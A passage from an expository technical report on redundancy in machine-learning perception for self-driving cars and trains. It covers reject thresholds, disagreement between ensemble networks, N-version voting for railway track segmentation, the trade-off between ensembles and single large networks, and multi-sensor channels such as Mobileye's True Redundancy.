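If a wrong speed limit is ten times as harmful as a missing one, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If a wrong one is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold rises to 99%. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold drops to zero and the system should always answer.

Chow's rule also shows why comparing outputs is useful. When two equally good variants disagree, each is right with a probability of about one half, so withholding the output is better if a wrong output is more than twice as bad as a missing one. When they agree, the answer is right with a probability of 90.25/90.5, or 99.7%, so withholding it is better only if a wrong output is more than about 360 times as bad as a missing one.

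The same reasoning gives a break-even point between comparing two variants and voting among three. The third variant matters only when the first two disagree, and it then decides the vote. It is wrong with probability p, so asking it costs pW on average, while withholding costs R. Comparing two variants is therefore cheaper when

W/R > 1/p.

At p = 5%, withholding the decision is better than voting only if a wrong output is more than 20 times as harmful as a withheld one. Better variants raise this threshold, to 100 at p = 1%, which favours voting.

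This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the third variant. Images on which two networks disagree are likely to be difficult, so a third network will err on them more often than it does on average. If it errs on 30% of these images, the break-even ratio falls from 20 to about 3.

Engineers seldom know P. A network's stated probability is only an estimate, and if that estimate is 99% when the network is right only 90% of the time, Chow's rule will accept too many wrong answers. The rest of this case depends on finding a signal that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

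### The price of fewer wrong outputs

Engineers compare such signals with a curve. They rank the test inputs by certainty and let the system decide only those above a threshold. As they lower the threshold, they plot the error rate on the decided inputs against the share decided. With a useless signal, the curve is flat. For example, if a network misreads 50 of 1,000 images and the system withholds 100 decisions at random, about 45 errors remain among 900 images, which is still 5%. With a perfect signal, the system could withhold only the 50 wrong answers and make no errors on the other 950.

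A real signal lies between these extremes. Khokhar and colleagues assess it by the share of wrong outputs that the system withholds and the share of withheld outputs that were wrong. Two variants with independent errors of 5% do very well on the first measure, because the second variant exposes 95% of the first one's errors. But the first variant was right in half of the cases where the comparer withholds the output.

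The researchers measured this trade-off on three collections of images: flowers, food and facial expressions. They rotated some of the test images, added noise, changed the colours or attacked them, to imitate conditions absent from the training data. One version of their system used the network DenseNet121 and withheld its answer only if a second network flagged the input as suspicious. On average, it was right on 78.7% of images, wrong on 18.1% and withheld its answer on 3.2%. Another version withheld every answer to which DenseNet121 gave a probability below 80%. Wrong answers fell to 5.1%, but correct ones fell to 62.2%, and the system withheld almost a third of its answers. It was still wrong on 7.6% of the images it did decide.

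On the flower images, only about 30% of the answers that this threshold withheld were wrong, so it discarded about two correct answers for every error it stopped. But in a test with readings from equipment with air and oil leaks, where 12.6% of a classifier's outputs were wrong, a check on the input removed almost all of the errors and withheld almost no correct outputs. The difference suggests that engineers have to measure the curve for each task.

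A threshold can also be applied to the gap between a network's two highest class scores. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test of this on a compact image classifier. A higher threshold reduced wrong outputs only marginally and left more inputs undecided. The useful threshold also differed between versions of the classifier.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

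Thresholds on a single network work poorly partly because networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Khokhar and colleagues cite work by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showing that a common type of network is almost always highly confident far from its training examples. Several networks may give different outputs for such an input, because training hasn't taught them a common answer.

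In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell turned this into a popular method called deep ensembles. They trained several networks from different random starting weights and averaged their probabilities. If the networks put probability on different classes, the average is spread across those classes, and the system can report that it is uncertain.

The uncertainty of the average has two parts. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for the class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

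H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it reaches 1 when two classes have a probability of one half each. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, and

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the networks + disagreement between them.

Suppose two networks have to choose between 50 and 80. If each gives both signs a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1, all of it from the networks' own uncertainty, so the disagreement is 0. If one gives 50 a probability of 0.99 and the other gives 80 a probability of 0.99, the average for each sign is still 0.5 and the total is still 1, but each network's own uncertainty is only 0.08, so the disagreement is 0.92. In the first case, the sign may be too small or blurred to read, and a closer image could help. In the second, at least one network has learned something wrong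 that affects how it reads this image.

A comparer that uses only each network's first choice cannot distinguish a narrow lead from a clear one. It withholds the decision when different signs score highest in two networks by a small margin, and outputs a sign when the same one scores highest in both by a small margin. Some designs therefore combine disagreement with the networks' confidence scores.

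### How well disagreement predicts error

Khokhar and colleagues tested a voter of this kind, which outputs a class when enough of its members agree and otherwise withholds its decision. For images, it had three members, each a different network with its own check for suspicious inputs, low confidence, or both. It let through the fewest wrong outputs of all the designs they compared, on both images and other data. Because the members could also withhold their own answers, the result does not isolate the effect of disagreement between them.

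Their test on altered images alone is less favourable. The table shows how often four designs withheld the decision.

| Design | Facial expressions | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with an 80% threshold | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Voting among three networks | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Weighted voting among the same three | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| One network with a second checking the input | 99% | 83% | 86% |

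Plain voting was hardly better at recognising images as unfamiliar than a threshold on a single network. Khokhar and colleagues treat a 100% recognition rate as ideal, which is too strict, because a network may still classify a slightly altered image correctly. Even so, on the flower and food images, disagreement between networks was a weak sign that an image was unfamiliar.

Using many more networks gave a better result. In *Herds of Dumb Models*, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández (2024) generated small networks with random layers and settings and trained each on a random fifth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged about 80% accuracy. The researchers put 128 of them into eight groups of 16. Each group could name a class or answer "I don't know", and the system gave an output only if all eight groups named the same class.

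The eight groups agreed on a class for 134 of the 300 test images, and were right each time. A single group, averaged over the eight, decided about 60% of the images and was wrong on 1.7% of those. The full system avoided errors by leaving 166 images, more than half, without an agreed answer. The published table lists only 74 of these as "I don't know" and does not account for the other 92. With no errors in 134 decisions, the true error rate could still be around 2%.

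The same system processed 300 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes differ from those it had learned. A single group gave an answer for about 14% of them, while all eight groups agreed on 15 images, or 5%. Mc Guire and colleagues checked these 15 by hand and counted only four as real errors, because most of the others showed things, such as vehicles, that fit a CIFAR-10 class under another name. They concede that the system still rejects too many inputs for practical use.

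### Finding the track ahead of a train

*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (Jaß and Thomas, 2025) describes a system that combines voting and withholding. A driverless train must identify which part of the camera image shows its own track, because an obstacle there would be dangerous. Jaß and Thomas trained three networks to label each pixel as the train's track or as background. WCID, the smallest, has about 500,000 weights and comes from research on car lanes. VGG16-UNet passes fine detail from its early layers to its late ones, which helps with distant track that takes up few pixels. MobileNet–SegNet suits the limited computers on board a train.

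Jaß and Thomas used 15,519 images. Of these, 8,500 came from RailSem19, a public collection of views from the driver's cab. The other 7,019 were frames from videos of Norway's Nordland line in all four seasons, in which they marked the track by hand. They trained the networks on 10,863 images and kept 2,328 each for validation and testing. All the test images show the Norwegian line, which also supplied 3,897 of the training images, so the test is weak evidence of how the networks would perform on unfamiliar routes. Jaß and Thomas add that most of the test scenes are simple.

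The networks did well on their own. Each mask (the set of pixels marked as track) had a score that measured its overlap with the correct one. VGG16-UNet and MobileNet–SegNet averaged about 0.95, and WCID was slightly worse. But each network also produced a few masks that missed the track almost completely.

#### Two ways to combine the masks

The first voter, maximum-confidence voting, outputs the whole mask of the most confident network. A segmentation network gives a probability for each pixel but not for the whole mask, so Jaß and Thomas calculate a confidence score for the mask. A pixel counts as track if its probability p is above a threshold θ, which they set at 0.46. The confidence in the track is the average of (p − θ)/(1 − θ) over all track pixels, so a track pixel with a probability of 0.73 contributes 0.5. The confidence in the background is the average of (θ − p)/θ over all other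 pixels. The network's confidence is the mean of the two averages.

This voter chose the best of the three masks for 56.9% of the test images, the second best for 32.7% and the worst for 10.4%. It can never do better than the best network on a given image, and one overconfident network can make it choose a worse mask. In a dark tunnel, MobileNet–SegNet found no track but reported a confidence of 1.0. The voter selected this empty mask, although the other two networks had found at least part of the track. The networks made 25 mistakes of this kind across the test set, but the voter selected only this one.

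The second voter, pixel-majority voting, labels a pixel as track if at least two networks do. Its mask was better than all three networks' masks for 32.0% of the images and better than two of them for another 52.1%. In 13 images it was worse than all three, though never by more than 0.01. Voting worked well here partly because the networks made errors in different places. In one image, all three marked some false track to the left of the real track, but the false areas differed enough for the vote to remove them.

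#### Deciding whether to trust the result

Jaß and Thomas then used disagreement to adjust the system's confidence. They compared the masks in pairs and multiplied the confidence in the combined mask by the average overlap:

adjusted confidence = confidence × (overlap₁₂ + overlap₁₃ + overlap₂₃) / 3.

If the result is below 0.56, the train should slow down or stop. Suppose two networks find the track and overlap by 0.95, while the third finds nothing. The average overlap across the three pairs is 0.95/3, or 0.32, so the system withholds the decision even if the confidence is 1. The pixel vote would still have produced a good mask, because two of the three networks were right. The system therefore draws the track by majority vote but requires close to unanimous agreement before the train may rely on it.

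A single network's confidence stayed above about 0.5 even when its mask was useless, whereas the adjusted confidence ranged from 0 to 1 and followed the actual quality more closely. Part of this change is automatic, because multiplying the confidence by an overlap of at most 1 can never raise it. The pixel probabilities also improved. Above 0.6, the two larger networks overstated how likely a pixel was to be track, while both combined systems understated it at almost every level.

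Jaß and Thomas conclude that the system detects wrong masks more reliably than a single network. They do not report how many wrong masks it caught or how many good ones it rejected at the threshold of 0.56, the figures an engineer would most want to know. Raising the threshold improved the average quality of the accepted masks only slightly, and above 0.8 the share of accepted masks fell steeply.

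The threshold of 0.56 is also open to question. Jaß and Thomas plotted quality and availability against the threshold and chose the point where the curves cross. That point ignores how much worse a wrong track is than an unnecessary stop, which Chow's rule takes into account. They also set both thresholds on the test images, so the results may be somewhat better than the system would achieve on new ones. Overlap doesn't measure danger directly either, since a ragged edge and a mask that drifts towards the neighbouring track can lower it by the same amount. Jaß and Thomas recommend measuring the error in the position of the track's centre line instead.

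### What the vehicle does next

At 30 frames a second, a comparer that withholds 9.5% of its decisions withholds almost three every second. A car can't brake each time, so the first fallback is usually to wait for the next frame. If the variants' errors were independent from frame to frame, waiting would solve most of the problem. Fewer than one in 100,000 five-frame sequences would have all five decisions withheld, and retrying until the variants agree would raise the share of wrong outputs only from 0.25% to 0.28%.

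But successive frames look almost the same, so variants that disagree on one will often disagree on the next. If a withheld decision has an 80% chance of being followed by another, about 4% of sequences begin with five withheld decisions in a row. Waiting works best when the view is changing, as when a car approaches a distant sign or a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

The limit on consecutive skips has to depend on the car's speed and its distance from the possible obstacle. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If its detectors disagree about a possible pedestrian 40 metres ahead, it can travel for another 21 metres, which takes 1.5 seconds or about 44 frames, before it has to brake. At 100 km/h it needs 77 metres to stop, so it would have to brake at once. The limit also has to leave a margin for delays in the brakes,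 which this calculation ignores.

Slowing down gives the car more time and more frames before it reaches the object. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a car could also check an uncertain sign against GPS data or ask the driver to take over. A map may show the usual speed limit but not a temporary one, and a driver who was looking elsewhere needs time to understand the situation. For traffic lights and signs, Khokhar and colleagues consider an occasional omission acceptable if the correct reading still comes early enough for emergency braking or evasive steering. For pedestrians, they expect an omission to trigger emergency braking.

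Components in railway systems already exchange messages in regular cycles, and the system treats a component as faulty when it sends nothing for many cycles. A classifier that repeatedly withholds its output would fit this scheme, because the system would stop it and enter a safe state.

The system could also pass the input to another network. Khokhar and colleagues tested chains in which each network answers only if the one before it has withheld its answer. The result depended on the last network. If it rarely withheld, the chain left few inputs unanswered but made about as many errors as an ordinary classifier. The networks were also often unsure about the same images. With thresholds of 80%, DenseNet121 withheld its answer on 33% of the images, InceptionV3 on 28%, and both on 23%. InceptionV3 would therefore have left undecided about 70% of the images on which DenseNet121 withheld.

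### When stopping is dangerous

Critics object that withholding a decision reduces wrong outputs, but the vehicle still has to do something, and stopping can be dangerous too. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Khokhar and colleagues accept that a missing output in aerospace must not shut the equipment down. In Wen and colleagues' reliability model, two variants do better than three even with regular restarts, but they say this advantage disappears where skipping an output is unsafe.

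Supporters can reply that voting does not remove the uncertainty either. If two variants read a speed limit sign as 80 and one reads it as 50, a majority voter outputs 80, and the car drives on as if all three had agreed. A system that keeps the disagreement can choose an action that is acceptable whichever variant is right, without having to stop the car. For example, it can drive at 50 until it sees the next sign, or slow down for a pedestrian who may not be there.

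This works only if one reading is clearly safer to act on. If one network places the free lane on the left and another places it on the right, steering between them may be the worst choice. Withholding the decision is then nearly as harmful as a wrong output, and Chow's rule favours the most likely answer. With three variants, that would usually be the majority's answer.

Despite this objection, withholding a decision is still useful, though only in some settings. A train on an open line can usually slow down, and a car in a city often can. In these settings, a withheld decision may do little harm compared with a wrong one, even if it occurs fairly often. For a function that must always produce an output, engineers would need a fallback that still works when the networks disagree. The chains of image classifiers suggest that another network looking at the same image will often be a poor fallback.

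## The case for one better network instead

A car's computer can do only a limited amount of arithmetic for each camera frame. If three variants each get a third of it, each will probably be weaker than a single network that uses all of it. Some engineers therefore prefer one strong network. The detector tests give them some support, since RetinaNet alone scored higher than every majority vote among three detectors.

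### One good program or several

Hatton considered the same choice for conventional software in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) and favoured several versions, especially where failures are expensive.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) set out Hatton's reasoning in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. Suppose the same money buys either three ordinary programs or one state-of-the-art program. If a majority vote of the three fails a tenth as often as one ordinary program, the state-of-the-art program must be more than ten times as reliable as an ordinary one to be the better choice. Hatton judged that voting improves reliability more than better development does. He also expected the gain from voting to grow as programs improve. If errors are independent, it grows from a factor of about 7 when each program fails 5% of the time to about 34 when each fails 1% of the time.

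Hatton accepted that separately written programs often fail together, but assumed the gain from voting would still grow, but more slowly. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against two earlier experiments. In the first, Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs on a million test inputs. On average, a vote among three programs failed 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 480. To imitate better development, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one at a time. The factor fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen.

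The second experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor failures, mostly showed the opposite trend. The factor was about 64 when a single program failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only 2 when it failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but they conclude that nobody can assume several versions are the better investment without measuring how often the versions fail together. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha went further in 2001, arguing that a fixed development budget is almost always better spent on one reliable program.

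*N-Version Programming for ML Components* (Gujarati, Gopalakrishnan and Pattabiraman, 2020) points out that another neural network variant takes more computation but no extra programming, so engineers could create hundreds. This moves the main cost from development, which a company pays for once, to computation in every vehicle on every frame. The paper also notes that networks are often right only 75% to 90% of the time. At those rates, a vote among three variants with independent errors fails only 1.6 to 3.6 times less often than one variant, so a better network has much less to beat than Hatton's better program did.

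### One large network against four small ones

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether several networks offer anything that one larger network cannot. They averaged the predicted probabilities of four copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, trained from different starting weights, and compared the result with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4.

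They scored both with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its correct value (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). Both scored about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected the same way but harder for networks.

Abe and colleagues then measured, image by image, how much each system improved on a single ResNet-18. The two systems' improvements correlated at 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the newer ones, so the four networks and the large network helped on mostly the same images.

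They also examined two advantages that researchers often claim for ensembles. One is that the members disagree more on unfamiliar images, which serves as a warning. Disagreement did rise on such images, but so did each member's own uncertainty. At the same level of uncertainty, the members disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The extra disagreement therefore added little to what the members' probabilities already showed about whether an image was unfamiliar.

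The other claimed advantage is that ensembles lose less accuracy when conditions change. Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones for 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The points lay close to a straight line, and the points for ensembles lay on almost the same line. Combining different architectures didn't change this. An ensemble was more accurate than its members on shifted images, but no more accurate than a single network that matched it on familiar images.

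Abe and colleagues found no reason to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network, apart from practical ones such as cost. They add that ensembles are a simple and reliable way to improve accuracy, and that training one network to match them can be difficult.

This evidence has two gaps when applied to a vehicle. The researchers matched the systems by performance rather than computation, so the result does not show which needs less computation. They also averaged the outputs and did not test a comparer that withholds a decision when the networks disagree. Disagreement may expose a particular wrong answer even if it is a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar.

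### What redundancy costs in a vehicle

The training, memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of separate networks, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes in a study of small on-board computers. The benefit grows more slowly. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which five networks did clearly better than one, but going beyond ten added little.

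Variants that share one processor run in turn, so their times add up, while variants on separate processors take as long as the slowest one. If each of three variants misses its deadline on 1% of frames, independently of the others, a system that needs all three outputs must wait or withhold its decision on about 3% of frames. A majority voter can proceed as soon as two agree. Parallel processors shorten the delay but do not reduce the amount of arithmetic, so three equal variants use roughly three times the energy of one.

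The voter's own failures also set a lower limit on the system's error rate, as von Neumann's formula shows. A single network needs no voter, although it still needs other software to check and pass on its output.

### Several small networks at equal cost

Supporters of several networks reply that a bigger network also needs more computation, and that each increase in size improves accuracy less than the last. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, compared the two approaches by floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual measure of a network's computation. Eight small networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80 million operations, while one much wider network needed 150 million to match them.

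Whether one larger network was a better use of computation than several smaller ones depended on their size. EfficientNet is a family of image classifiers numbered from B0, the smallest, to B7. Combining several B0 networks was a worse use of computation than using one B1, but two B3 networks beat one B4 with fewer operations. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern on ImageNet in *Wisdom of Committees*. A single network again did better at small sizes, but two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with 20.5 billion operations instead of 37 billion.

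Wang and colleagues suggest that a small network makes errors mainly because it is too simple for the task, and its copies share that weakness. In their explanation, a large network's errors depend more on chance differences in training, which averaging can cancel out.

Kondratyuk and colleagues also let a computer search for sets of networks with different architectures. For the same delay, these sets were no more accurate than several separately trained copies of the best single architecture. Different architectures may still help to expose errors.

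### Calling another network only when needed

Chains of classifiers like those Khokhar and colleagues tested, also called cascades, can save computation because many images never reach the later networks. Wang and colleagues built a cascade from one B3 and three B5 networks that matched B7's accuracy. It stopped after the B3 on 67.3% of images and needed all four networks on only 5.5%. On one of Google's AI chips, the cascade took an average of 23.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 126.6 for B7. A car at 100 km/h travels 0.6 metres in the shorter time and 3.5 metres in the longer.

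These figures are averages, but a vehicle has to meet its deadline on the hardest images too. One cascade that matched B6's accuracy used 4.1 billion operations on average but 25.9 billion at worst, while B6 always used 19.1 billion. When Wang and colleagues limited the worst case, they found another cascade with the same accuracy that used 4.2 billion on average and never more than 15 billion.

They also tested cascades of segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Deciding once for the whole image whether to run the second network took more computation than the larger network alone. Deciding separately for small squares of the image cut the computation by about a fifth at the same quality.

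A cascade has a serious weakness as a way to catch errors because it runs the second network only when the first network's confidence is low, so a high-confidence mistake goes unchecked. In the four-network cascade, the first network alone processed about two thirds of the images.

### What sharing weights does to independence

Another way to save is to let the variants share parts. In BatchEnsemble, all members share a table of weights W in each layer, and member i adjusts it with two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ:

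Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, and each member multiplies every weight by one factor for its row and one for its column. For a layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million. This mainly saves memory, because each member still does its own multiplication with the shared matrix.

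*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on heavily corrupted versions of its images. The table shows each method's accuracy and the part of its total uncertainty that comes from disagreement among its members.

| System | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Disagreement, normal | Disagreement, corrupted |
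|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – |
| Separate networks | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The BatchEnsemble members were nearly copies of one another, so a comparer would rarely have withheld a decision, even though nearly half of the answers on corrupted images were wrong. The method's developers reported better results with a larger network and longer training, so larger versions may behave differently from the one Zamyatin and colleagues tested.

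Other designs differ in what their members share. MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) trains one network to process several images at once, then gives it the same image in every position to get several answers. Packed-Ensembles places narrower networks side by side inside one, each with its own weights, so its members are smaller but more separate. Hydra gives one shared body several small output heads. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) puts almost all of Hydra's computation in the body, so extra heads add little computation. But if the body fails to register a pedestrian, the heads cannot recover the missing information.

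Keeping networks more separate takes more computation. In an example from *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026), partly merging two networks lowered their computation only from 2 times to 1.75 times that of one network.

Variants that share part of their training are more alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models together and then let them continue separately. Their fitted formula implies that models that separate halfway through training have about 63% less disagreement than models trained separately from the start. Rewarding the models for disagreeing increased disagreement but made each model worse, which cancelled most of the benefit.

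### Recent comparisons at equal cost

*Virtual neural networks* (2026) makes a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 using ConvNeXt, a more recent family of image classifiers. Each reported accuracy is the best of five runs.

| System | Weights, millions | Accuracy | Time for 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smallest network | 3.4 | 78.59% | 4 ms |
| Two smallest networks | 6.8 | 79.90% | 8 ms |
| One medium network | 8.5 | 80.16% | 4 ms |
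| Three smallest networks | 10.1 | 80.58% | 12 ms |
| Four smallest networks | 13.5 | 81.05% | 16 ms |
| One larger network | 15.0 | 80.89% | 5 ms |

With a similar number of weights, the four small networks and the larger one are almost equally accurate. The small networks score 0.16 points higher, a difference too small to mean much, and take three times as long when they run one after another. On four processors, they could finish in about 4 milliseconds.

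A single network can also compete with several at recognising unfamiliar images. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares five separate networks with MoDEX, one network that combines several internal opinions in a single run. The five networks were 92.55% accurate on CIFAR-10, and MoDEX was 92.46% accurate. MoDEX scored 91.6 out of 100 at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, while the five networks scored 84.8. The five were very slightly better at identifying their own mistakes.

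Much of the other recent evidence comes from language models, where the result depends on which resource is limited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training text and allowed unlimited computation. Together, three models with 300 million weights each predicted new text better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave groups and single models equal budgets, and most groups of two or three models did worse than one larger model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the researchers' formulas predict that groups will eventually do better.

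Whether a single network beats an ensemble can also depend on the size limits researchers set. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), a single network won at large budgets when it could be much wider than the ensemble's members and the ensemble was limited to 32 members.

Shared errors limit how much extra variants can help. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) represents yes-or-no answers from language models by giving each question a hidden difficulty that affects every model. If each model is right 95% of the time and this shared difficulty accounts for half of the variation in the hidden scores that decide their errors, even combining infinitely many models gives wrong answers to 1% of questions. A single model with an error rate below 1% would be more accurate than the whole group combined.

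Neither a single network nor a group of several is more accurate in general. A single network is usually the better choice when the networks are small, as many on-board networks are, but several can be better when the networks are large or training data is scarce. None of the recent comparisons used road or rail images, so an engineer would have to repeat them with the vehicle's own detectors and processors.

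### A second opinion at run time

These comparisons mostly measure how often the final answer is right, but a safety engineer also wants to know when it is wrong. A single network's reading and its confidence come from the same weights. If the network reads an 80 sign as 30 with 99% confidence, there is no second reading to check it against. Merging several networks into one has the same drawback. Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the improvement, but a system that runs only that model cannot compare the eight outputs.

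Adding a second network is worthwhile only if its errors differ enough from those of the first. Suppose an engineer can afford either one network with an error rate of 1% or two variants with error rates of 5% each. If the second variant errs on a fifth of the images that the first misreads, both are wrong on 1% of images. The comparer then lets through no more wrong outputs than the single network would, but it withholds a decision on at least 8% of images. If the second variant errs on two fifths of the images that the first misreads, both are wrong on 2% of images, and the single network may well be safer.

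The engineer does not have to split the computing power equally, however. EfficientNet-B3 needs only about 5% of B7's arithmetic, so a small network can check a large one with little extra computation. Suppose the large network is wrong on 1% of images and the small one on 5%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer for at most 0.05% of images. Even if the small network were also wrong on 40% of the images the large one gets wrong, comparing them would still stop 60% of the large network's wrong outputs, while withholding about 5% of all decisions.

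## The case for different sensors

A small network can check a large one only if the camera image contains what the large network missed. When low sun washes out the part of the image where a pedestrian is standing, every variant that reads the image lacks the same information, whatever its architecture or training data. Some engineers therefore want the variants to use different sensors. Radar and lidar do not depend on sunlight, so they may still detect the pedestrian.

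### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. It has high resolution and a low price, and it is the only one of the three sensors that records colour, which a car needs to tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from the geometry of the image.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The light covers the distance d twice, so

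d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the pulse returns. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Many such measurements together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces around the car.

Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. It measures distance, and it can also measure speed because waves returning from an approaching object have a higher frequency. At 77 gigahertz, an approach speed of 10 metres per second raises the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. Conventional radar has much coarser resolution than a camera or lidar.

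*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how these sensors fail. The table shows the effect of four common conditions.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Poor image | Little effect | Little effect |
| Low sun | Glare hides parts of the image | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fog, heavy rain or snow | Low contrast | Shorter range, fewer points | Mostly works |
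| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocked view | Blocked laser beam | Weaker signal |

Each sensor also has its own problems. Very dark surfaces absorb a lidar's pulses, and another car's lidar can add false points. Radar waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. A camera's pixels can fail, and Possenti and colleagues list lidar lasers among the things that can permanently damage them.

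### One fused network or separate channels

Engineers can combine data from these sensors early or late. In early fusion, one network receives all the data and produces one description of the surroundings. In late fusion, each sensor or group of sensors has a separate channel with its own network, and a voter combines the networks' results.

Early fusion combines the sensors' strengths. For example, the camera data may show that an object is a cyclist, while the lidar data give its exact distance. Possenti and colleagues cite fused networks that detect objects better in fog or keep working when one sensor degrades. They add that fusion can hide a sensor's failure without identifying the failed sensor.

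Like any single network, a fused network produces only one result, with no second result to check it against. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the sensors in such a system overlap but are not independent. If the designers relied on all three sensors for an accurate result, the system may fail when mud covers the camera lens or a metal plate in the road disrupts the radar.

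Training can make this dependence worse. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give an artificial example in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The correct answer is +1 or −1. Two simple inputs, representing radar and lidar, each give the answer directly but are wrong with a small probability ε. The camera data are equally reliable but harder to use, because a network has to learn to multiply three numbers to get the answer.

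If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the data stays at an error rate of ε for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera task alone. If ε is one in 1,000, that is about a thousand times as long. This is probably because the easy inputs already give the right answer on nearly every training example, so learning the hard one would reduce the error only slightly. The example assumes independent errors, and it does not show how much this problem affects real fused networks.

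### Mobileye's True Redundancy

Mobileye's True Redundancy design has two channels, one for cameras and the other for radar and lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company's description of the design, describes both channels as "sensing all elements of the environment and each building a full model". According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company ran one test fleet with cameras only and another with radar and lidar only. In the finished vehicle, the camera channel is the main one and the radar and lidar channel is a backup.

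In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. He calculates this by multiplying the two phones' crash probabilities. He also concedes that driving with cameras alone is much harder than driving with all the sensors fused.

Mobileye applies the same multiplication to missed objects. If each channel misses one object in 1,000, both channels miss the same object one time in a million. This is correct only if their errors are independent. The car must also treat an object as real whenever either channel detects it, so it reacts to the false detections of both.

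The company claims that separate channels are also far easier to test. It says a fused system would need hundreds of millions of hours of driving data after every software update, while separate channels need only tens of thousands. If both channels are allowed to fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, each is allowed to fail about once in 32,000 hours (the square root of a billion), and engineers can test each one against that easier target.

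*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's approach mathematically, allows for some dependence. It considers three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Each misses a danger with probability p at most and reports a false one with probability p at most. For any two of them, the probability that both make the same kind of mistake is at most c × p², where c is 1 if the errors are independent. With three pairs and two kinds of mistake, this gives

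P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp².

With p at one in 100,000 and c = 1, the limit is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the paper's target of one in a billion per hour. With c = 100, the limit is 60 in a billion, which is above the target. The claimed saving in test data therefore depends on c being small, and showing that c is small would also take a great deal of data.

The paper argues that c is small but does not measure it. Bad weather affects a camera but not radar, while metal objects can mislead radar but not a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report false ones. The paper adds that these false reports would make the car drive slowly, making an emergency stop less dangerous. But fog also shortens a lidar's range, as Possenti and colleagues note, so both sensors could miss the same distant car.

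### Errors that different sensors share

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives another example of a shared error. The software that processes radar and lidar data sometimes has trouble separating stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that both will miss the same stopped vehicle.

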